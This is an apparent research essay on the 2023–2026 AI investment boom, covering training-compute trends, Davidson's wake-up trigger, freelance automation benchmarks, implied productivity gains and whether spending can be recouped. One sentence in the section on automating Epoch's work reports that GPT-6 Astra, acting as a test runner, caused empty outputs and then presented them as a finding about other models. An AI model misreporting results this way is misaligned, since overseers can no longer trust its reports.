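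The test has little power to detect a change after ChatGPT, because the data end only 18 months later. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year from February 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. A better check is to extend a trend line from an old model and see whether later models fall on it. Epoch AI started its line at GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations and released in May 2020, and extended the line at fourfold a year to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The table extends the same line to 2026.

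| Model | Release | Operations on the fourfold line | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest models of 2026 | around mid-2026 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of findings, is fairly reliable. The 2026 figure is much less reliable because it comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, and the release date is approximate. With those reservations, the fourfold trend has held through 2025 and into 2026, and the boom did not make it steeper.

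Other published growth rates differ a little. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still put growth at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest models of 2026 would have used about four times as much compute as the forum post estimates. The fivefold rate comes from the top five models over the whole period, so a slowdown in the last year or two would barely change it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 3.5-fold a year, based on twelve models released since 2012. That rate is probably slightly low, since it puts training runs in 2026 at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, fewer than Grok 4 used the year before.

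The supercomputers that developers train on also grew steadily. According to Epoch AI, from 2019 onwards the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and the cost of buying one doubled every 13 months, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. Total chip sales jumped in 2023, while the largest systems and the largest runs grew at close to their usual pace. Most of the extra chips must therefore have gone to more buyers and more uses. The break was in how widely companies bought AI hardware, and Davidson's model has no variable for that.

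### Ordinary reasons for a break

Some of the change in 2023 and 2024 may have causes unrelated to new beliefs about AI, of which postponed spending is the best supported. Amazon and Meta cut their capex in 2023, and Alphabet had put off replacing old equipment. The four companies together spent about $62 billion less than the 31% trend over 2023 and 2024, then $70 billion more than the trend in 2025. Postponement can account for nearly all of the extra capex through 2025. It does not explain this year's excess of about $280 billion or the chip sales, which rose in the year when companies were cutting back elsewhere.

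Higher chip prices explain very little of the boom before 2026. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, an H100 costs $25,000 and an A100 $12,000, but the H100 provides about three times the computing power. Buyers who switched paid about a third less for the same amount of computing. These are fixed typical prices, so they would miss any premium buyers paid in 2023. According to *Trends in AI*, computing power per dollar was then nearly flat until mid-2024 and roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Prices did push up spending in 2026, when memory became more expensive and hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Without the rise in component costs, the four companies' guidance would still be around $635 billion, about 40% above the old trend.

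Another possible cause is a change in how developers use chips. They previously used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for post-training, which refines its behaviour. Around September 2024 they found ways to use far more post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could instead use $20 million and $2 million.

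OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Although the largest runs kept growing, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers were increasing post-training so fast that within about a year it would use as much compute as pre-training.

Reasoning models also need more compute per use because they write much more text for each answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that by mid-2026, demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. This helps explain why capex kept rising while the best models grew slowly, but it is too recent to explain the break in 2023. In 2024, at least at OpenAI, most compute went to experiments rather than to serving customers, according to Epoch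 AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### What limits growth at this pace

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity for one campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
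| Electricity for linked sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Production of chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as signals pass through the model and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by 2030. To estimate its power needs, they started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would still need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

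The researchers expected electricity to run short first and chip production second, but in 2025 the order was different. Epoch AI found that AI chip output that year depended on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, as Dean had predicted, and not on the supply of processors. Longer training runs will also eventually stop helping, because developers that train for too long miss improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips to compensate.

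The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, models in 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's. Starting from Grok 4, that would be about 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations, seven times what Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible. If training compute instead grew fourfold a year from GPT-3, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in early 2030.

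Electricity forecasts suggest that neither pace will last for AI computing as a whole. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expected data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling. That tripling is growth of 25% a year. Chips also do about 28% more computing per watt each year, so the computing power in use would grow about 1.6-fold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year. To keep that up until 2030, AI data centres would need about 35 times as much electricity as in 2025.

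The IEA's forecast for 2030 has hardly changed even though companies have spent far more than almost anyone expected. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks with years-long lead times, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, and that some American developers are generating electricity on site because grid connections take so long.

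The IEA's annual outlook, published in November 2026, raised the 2030 figure only slightly, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). It counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts and forecasts $4 trillion of spending (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $800 billion a year, less than the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI this year. The two totals may count different things, but if they don't, the agency expects spending to level off almost immediately.

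Money can shorten some of these delays but not remove them. *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open in 2028 are already under construction or in planning. The largest known site has computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, and a Meta site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That implies that the largest site's computing power will grow about 2.2-fold a year, though another site may overtake Meta's before then. The record grew faster in the past, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

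The size of the companies also limits how long capex can grow this fast. In the second quarter of 2025, hyperscale operators spent $127 billion on capex out of revenues of $720 billion, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025). Capex had risen 72% in a year, while revenue had been growing about 10% a year. If both rates continued, capex would exceed the companies' entire revenue in just under four years. The companies began the boom with unusually large cash reserves, which they can spend only once. S&P Global calculates that in 2021 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held 3.3 times their annual capex in cash, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the cash capex of five hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

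### Can growth this fast be ordinary?

One objection to this reading is that the earlier trend doesn't explain why growth continued. Companies chose each year to keep expanding at the same rate, and ordinary industries don't keep expanding this fast unless they expect an extraordinary payoff. Epoch AI's 2024 study compares AI training compute, which grew fourfold a year, with other technologies during their fastest growth. Annual growth was twofold for mobile phone adoption in the 1980s, 1.5-fold for solar capacity in the 2000s, and 3.3-fold for human genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015.

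These comparisons make AI look more exceptional than it is, because the fourfold figure includes cheaper computing and longer runs. The four companies' capex has grown 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, a rate similar to that of solar capacity. But AI is already a larger industry than solar power was in the 2000s. The IEA notes that five technology companies now spend more on capex than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. S&P Global reports that analysts expect those five (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) to account for 52% of S&P 500 capex by 2028, up from 13% in 2020.

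Sustaining a constant growth rate also requires larger increases in spending each year. On the 31% trend, the four companies had to add $7 billion in 2016 and would have to add $106 billion in 2026. They plan to add more than $300 billion. Executives might approve $7 billion because cloud sales are growing, but they need a much larger expected return to approve the increases of 2026. Spending could therefore have stayed on trend even if investors came to expect much more of AI, as long as their expectations changed gradually. Davidson's pre-wake-up path assumes something like this, since spending on the largest training run rises 400-fold in eight years.

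The objection will become harder to answer if the growth continues. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply has grown, by taking a larger share of it. In You's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and increase it fourfold a year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once they could take no more share, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capex every year. If capex were $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, more than a twentieth of world output. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

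## Could AI do enough in 2024 and 2025 to set off the modelled wake-up?

In Davidson's model, the wake-up starts when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. AI probably could not do that in 2024 or 2025, but probably could by late 2026. Companies therefore probably raised their spending before AI had met that condition. They spent as though they expected AI to reach about that level within a few years, although competition between them would have led to some of that spending anyway.

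### Surveys and experiments up to early 2025

No statistical agency measures the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within a year, so any estimate has to start from a proxy, such as the working time that AI already saves. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) surveyed American workers in November 2024. Workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours on average. Averaged over all workers, most of whom did not use it, the saving was 1.4%.

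The lower figure understates what AI could have done, because many people had not tried it and because the survey includes hours of physical work, which the trigger leaves out. The higher figure is a rough guess at the effect of everyone using AI as much as the early users did, and it is probably too high, since people with the most to gain tend to adopt a tool first. Neither figure includes the effect of companies redesigning their work around AI, which could have raised the share. Still, even with universal use at the early users' rate, the saving would have been just under 6% in late 2024.

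Experiments don't rely on people to judge their own savings, but their results depend heavily on the task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half finished about 40% faster and produced better work. In early 2025, the AI evaluator METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Chatbots are unusually well suited to short, self-contained writing, but AI is an unusually poor fit for familiar code because it has to work out things the programmer already knows. Workers who report their savings in surveys may overestimate them as these programmers did.

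Davidson's model offers another check because it converts training compute into the share of tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10³⁶. Grok 4, the largest run of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2020, that run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, roughly 800 times short of the 20% mark. It would have met the 6% trigger only if reaching 6% takes at least 800 times less compute than reaching 20%. By the same calculation, the largest models of 2026 are about 100 times short of the 20% mark. However, Davidson's uncertainty about these requirements spans many orders of magnitude, and the results from 2026 suggest that he set them too high.

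### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct test of whether AI can replace paid work is to give it whole freelance jobs. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished product. The projects include video animation, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

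An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained human graders compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Detailed checklists proved unreliable because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so graders judge the whole product.

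| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | – |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3%; GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The earlier scores, up to July 2026, come from the Center for AI Safety, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). The Center created the index with the data company Scale AI.

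Some of the rise came from a better setup around the models. In July the agents worked with a second AI that played a demanding client. This AI opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models $50. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

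Several differences tend to make the automation rate lower than the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do. A project contains many tasks, and one serious error can spoil the whole. If a project has ten independent steps and an agent gets each right 69% of the time, it completes the project only 2.5% of the time. At 92% per step, it succeeds about 43% of the time. An agent that failed nearly every project in 2025 could therefore have done much of the work in them. Mazeika and colleagues note that AI was already close to human quality on some shorter tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their projects also include relatively little of the software and writing work that AI did best. The study left out back-end programming, for example, because graders could not easily assess it in a web browser.

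Other differences push the rate up. Freelance briefs have to be complete enough for a stranger to follow, while employees depend on unwritten knowledge. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, all computer work, whereas Davidson's cognitive tasks include the thinking that plumbers and nurses do.

To allow for that last difference, we can ask how much of the world's cognitive work would have to resemble these projects for AI to reach 6%. At the 2025 rate, AI would fall short even if all cognitive work resembled them. At July's 16.1%, about 37% of cognitive work by value would have to, and at 41.3% only about 15%. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46% of American wages. The share is lower in poorer countries, but 15% of the world's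 cognitive work looks attainable.

"Readily" also means profitably. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, more than the average freelancer charged. At the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, each would cost about $360, which is below the average freelancer's price but above the median. That figure excludes the time a person needs to check the results. A customer could spend less by giving the agent only the kinds of project it tends to finish. But cost still matters, and in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that paying for Fable 5.2 is not justified for many tasks.

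### What organisations could automate in 2026

Tests on actual employees' work are less favourable to AI than the index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded them as they would grade a colleague. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported the empty answers as a finding about those models.

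A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the staff standard. By then Epoch had partly automated one task, basic chart-making, and removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping tasks once AI can do them biases the test, and one small research organisation is a poor sample of the economy. But the result shows that a model can complete two fifths of freelance projects and still need an employee to check all its other work.

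Anthropic comes closer to Davidson's definition, in which an organisation makes automation a priority and reorganises itself within a year. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents there outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Code per person and sales per representative rose, as did individual employees' output when they took up new tools. An agent's hour may be worth far less than a person's, so the ratio does not mean that AI did six sevenths of the work. Employees had also become the bottleneck. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic sells these tools and employs many programmers, so other companies could not expect the same results within a year.

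The evidence suggests that the share was above 6% in late 2026, though a lower figure is possible. To reach 6%, AI would need to take over only half the tasks in occupations that earn 12% of the world's wages, and software work alone goes some way toward that. If the share was still below the trigger, the most likely reason is a shortage of the chips needed to do the work at scale, since demand for AI output was already growing faster than supply by mid-2026. Customers have also been slow to replace people outright. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

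The most likely share is a few per cent for 2025 and lower for 2024. So the wake-up, as Davidson coded it, had not happened when buyers multiplied their purchases of AI chips in 2023, or when the hyperscalers sharply raised their capital spending in 2024 and 2025.

### What the spending implies about expectations

If the boom was a wake-up in the belief sense, the size of the budgets should reveal how much companies expected AI to do. Wachter and Wachter work backwards from one to the other. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector depends on its productivity and its capital:

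output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

In the model, productivity in the AI sector is normally constant, but on rare occasions a boom multiplies it. Companies add equipment until the yearly output from one more dollar's worth just covers its yearly cost. For AI equipment, the modelled cost is 40 cents, made up of a 15% return for investors and 25% for wear and obsolescence. Under the model's formula, the best amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so if a boom doubles productivity, companies want twice as much equipment and invest heavily until they have it.

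The size of the boom then follows in a few steps:

1. The five companies they count invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. A boom that multiplies productivity by G makes them want $620 billion × G. They build the difference at once and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.
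3. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, this costs $620 billion × (1.75G − 0.75).
4. The companies' spending over those years, including company forecasts for 2026 and an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027, adds up to $2.45 trillion. G must therefore be about 2.7.

So the companies spent as if AI had made their capital-intensive AI business about 2.7 times as productive. The estimate for 2027 accounts for 44% of the total, and no company had given formal guidance for that year. If capex stayed at the 2026 level instead, the factor would be about 2.4. If half of the $155 billion invested in 2022 was ordinary capex that never changed, the factor would be about 4.4. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would be between 3.4 and 5.0 if the catching-up came late in the period, as it has.

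### Implications for output and interest rates

Before the boom the AI sector produced about 3% of US output, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP. Automating roughly 5% of tasks would have the same effect, by the formula that links automation to output. The spending planned through 2027 is therefore consistent with companies expecting automation on about the scale of Davidson's trigger. The match is loose, because Wachter and Wachter count American output and Davidson counts the world's. Still, it suggests that the expectations behind the boom were large but far short of a full takeoff. Task-based estimates are much lower. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

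Their larger forecasts depend on more booms of the same size, with an assumed 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Additional booms | Probability | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They chose 50% because it is the most uncertain value possible, so the probabilities in the table are not estimates from the investment data. For the years after 2030, they use the S&P 500's dividend yield in May 2026, which implied that dividends would grow about 7% a year in the long run. In the model, that growth requires a 4% chance of another boom each year, because 4% of a 169% gain is a little under 7%.

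Interest rates would change little. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, which pushes rates up, but uncertainty about the future makes them save more. If investors are moderately risk-averse, the safe interest rate rises by at most about half a percentage point. The extra return they demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points if the AI sector eventually becomes the whole economy, and by 0.6 points or less if it stays at the size it reaches around 2030. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in American bond yields. A wake-up among investors might therefore leave bond yields almost unchanged, so steady yields are poor evidence against one.

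### What the inference assumes

The calculation works only if companies invest to make money and judge their prospects about right. Wachter and Wachter say their results depend on companies as a group not destroying value. A bubble like the fibre-optic building of the late 1990s would produce the same capital spending with no gain in productivity. Managers can also invest too little, out of caution or attachment to existing ways of working, and then the investment understates what AI can do.

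A less obvious assumption concerns timing. In the calculation the productivity boom has already happened before 2024, and companies respond to it. Yet Wachter and Wachter point out that the boom has not appeared in productivity data. Their own equations allow for a different explanation, because companies in the model also build in advance if they think a boom is coming. With a probability p of a 2.7-fold boom next year, the desired stock of equipment is multiplied by

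(1 − p + 1.93p)^1.5

where 1.93 is the immediate effect of the boom on output, before companies have added equipment. At p = 50%, the desired stock rises by 78% although AI can do nothing new. Building and maintaining that stock would cost about $1.46 trillion over four years, or 60% of the $2.45 trillion. At p = 100% the desired stock is 2.7 times as large, the same as after a boom that has already taken place. Investment figures therefore cannot show whether managers thought AI had improved or was about to. Given how little AI could automate in 2024, expectation is the better explanation for most of the early spending.

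### Other reasons to spend

Companies may also have spent because they feared losing to each other. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in 1980 that when the winner of a research race takes most of the reward, the contestants invest more than would be best for them as a group. Suppose that five equally matched companies compete for a prize worth $1 trillion and each thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. Each can justify spending up to $400 billion, so together they could spend twice what the prize is worth.

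On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Both were describing a bet in which a company loses money if it invests too much in AI but may lose its business if it invests too little. Such a bet can be worth taking even for an executive who thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

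Wachter and Wachter respond to the objection about competition by repeating their calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle, with Microsoft at 3.6-fold. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to take customers from its rivals would also want more equipment. A company that expected its market share to grow from one fifth to two fifths would double its capital even if AI did not improve. The variation between companies fits that explanation fairly well, since Oracle was the smallest of the five and had the most market share to gain.

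Cheap money is a weaker explanation. In the same model, a fall in the required return from 15% to 10% would raise the desired stock of AI equipment by only 22%. Even if investors demanded no return, the stock would only double, well short of 2.7-fold. AI equipment loses value so quickly that the return to investors is a minor part of its cost. The hyperscalers had large cash reserves and few other projects that could absorb them, which helps explain how they could expand so quickly. But they had the same reserves in 2021, and Amazon and Meta cut their capex in 2023. They have since begun to borrow, which they would not need to do if they had idle cash.

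Some of the people making these decisions expected far more from AI than the spending implies. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner might be running as early as 2026. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as adding 300 million workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion a year in total. That would take roughly four booms the size of the one in their calculation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that leaders of frontier laboratories were still forecasting AI that could do most valuable work within one to four years.

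The hyperscalers did not need to share these forecasts to act on them. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's estimated capex for 2027 partly on its contracts to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with 5 gigawatts. Microsoft's commitments to leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. A cloud company that signs a contract to supply an AI developer is betting that its customer, which is itself betting on advanced AI, can pay. Meta said in January 2025 that most of that year's capex was for its core business, which also suggests that expectations about advertising and ordinary products drove part of the boom.

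Some evidence of changed beliefs comes from outside the spending itself. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the same survey a year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2060 to 2028 over the four years to March 2026. These well-informed outsiders do not control hyperscalers' budgets, but their opinions shifted at about the time that buyers turned to AI chips. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because investors have their own money at risk. They also warn that forecasts can shape what they predict. If forecasts of early AGI persuaded companies to invest, the investment is not separate evidence that the forecasts are right.

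### Does spending ahead of the trigger confirm the models?

The boom fits Davidson's description of a wake-up, in which impressive demonstrations can draw in money early, better than it fits the rule in his simulation. ChatGPT was such a demonstration, and spending on AI chips rose 4.6-fold in the year after its release. On that view, the simulation's 6% threshold was only a guess at when people would notice, and investors noticed earlier.

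This defence lets the threshold move from 6% to 1% after the event, so a rise in spending at any time after 2022 would have confirmed the model. Under the rule as coded, spending should have sped up only when the share reached 6%. But buyers of AI chips departed from their old trend when it was about 1%, and the hyperscalers announced most of their 2026 plans in late January and early February of that year, when the best agents could complete at most about 4% of freelance projects. Anyone using the rule would have predicted the boom two or three years too late.

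The mistake matters less for the model's central quantity, the cost of the largest training run, which is what the wake-up mainly speeds up. That cost kept growing at about the pace Davidson expected beforehand. Investors who acted on expectations bought chips for many uses, whereas the simulation assumes that after a wake-up they will concentrate them on one enormous run. People who control large budgets may have believed more in useful AI products, which need many chips in many places, than in a single decisive system.

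A better rule would make investment depend on the share of tasks that companies expect AI to do within the equipment's lifetime. Wachter and Wachter's variable p is a simple version of this, and GATE goes further by letting a planner foresee the whole path. Such a rule would also allow a wake-up to reverse, because expectations can fall as quickly as they rose. In Davidson's simulation a wake-up is permanent, because AI never loses an ability it has gained. If p fell to 0, the companies in Wachter and Wachter's model would want only as much equipment as AI's present abilities justify, so they would stop expanding and let the surplus wear out at 25% a year.

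## Did the spending overshoot what AI can earn?

The AI capacity that the hyperscalers bought in 2024 and 2025 will probably earn back its cost if the chips stay in use for about four years or longer. A good return is more doubtful for their much larger 2026 purchases and for the investors who cover OpenAI's losses. Those investors could lose heavily even if the spending did not come too early for AI progress.

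### What one year's spending has to earn

To avoid an overshoot, capacity must earn back its cost plus a normal return for whoever financed it. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a condition for this:

AI revenue each year ≥ capex ÷ years of useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

They put no numbers into it, but the $380 billion that five companies spent in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's count, makes a convenient example. Suppose that:

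- $250 billion went on computing equipment and $130 billion on buildings and power systems that last 20 years
- investors need a return of 10% a year
- electricity, staff and maintenance take 40% of revenue.

The condition charges a return on the full investment every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. A level yearly payment, like the payment on a mortgage, avoids that:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

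where r is the cost of capital and L is the asset's life in years. The buildings need about $15 billion a year. The payment on the equipment depends on how long the chips last. Dividing the total by 0.6, the part of revenue left after running costs, gives the revenue needed.

| Working life of chips | Payment on equipment, $ billions a year | Revenue needed | Revenue needed if investors want 15% |
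|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 101 | 193 | 217 |
| 4 years | 79 | 157 | 181 |
| 6 years | 57 | 121 | 145 |

If the chips last three years instead of six, the revenue needed rises by 60% rather than doubling, because the buildings still last 20 years and a shorter loan costs less in interest. Chip life matters more than the cost of capital. Raising the required return to 15%, the rate Wachter and Wachter use, adds only 12% to 20%. If running costs took half of revenue, the revenue needed would rise by a fifth in every case.

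The $380 billion includes warehouses and ordinary servers. The four largest hyperscalers spent about $350 billion on AI over 2024 and 2025 combined. The capacity they bought needs to bring in roughly $110 billion a year if the chips last six years, $145 billion if they last four, and $180 billion if they last three.

This revenue can come from rent or from the company's own products, such as better-targeted advertisements. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, the rent is Microsoft's revenue and OpenAI's cost, so adding the two companies' sales would count the same money twice.

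### The sceptics of 2024 and 2025

The best-known calculation of the gap is *AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 essay by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn doubled Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year to cover the rest of the data centre, then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. This meant AI had to bring in $600 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was then about $3.4 billion a year, and even with generous guesses for other companies' AI revenue, Cahn found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

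His $600 billion is what customers would have to pay over the life of one year's chips. It is a yearly requirement only if companies keep buying chips at the same rate. They have since bought far more, so the required revenue has grown, although companies have longer to earn it than a quick reading of the essay suggests.

In the same month, Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve, given that companies planned to spend about that much on it. He doubted that it could do work complex enough to justify the cost. In September 2025, the consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing and would fall $800 billion short.

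In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued that the large technology companies were overstating their profits. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, which accountants call depreciation, and Burry said these companies assumed too long a life. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) contrasts his argument with the later rise in rents for old chips.

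Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. Depreciating the four hyperscalers' estimated $165 billion of 2025 computing equipment over six years adds $27.5 billion a year to their expenses, compared with $55 billion a year over three. The longer schedule raises reported profit in the early years without changing the cash they paid. But if the equipment becomes worthless after three years, the companies must write off the remaining $82.5 billion at once.

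Other critics worried about suppliers that financed their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use many Nvidia chips. In a simple version of this kind of deal, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. The deal can still make sense if the laboratory later finds customers, but the sales are not evidence that it will.

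### Revenue by late 2026

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than sceptics expected. Its amended share prospectus reported $16.95 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127% from an implied figure of about $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of this revenue came from customers paying for the tokens they used. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50%, apparently from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

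Together the two laboratories were selling at a rate of about $108 billion a year, about as much as Cahn had generously credited to the whole industry. He had assumed that the other technology giants would have to supply nearly all AI revenue.

Hyperscalers don't receive all of that, so the rent they collect is a better test of whether their spending will pay off. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic will spend about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. Together, that is about $79 billion, or 70% of what the capacity added in 2024 and 2025 needs to earn if chips last six years, 55% if they last four, and 44% if they last three.

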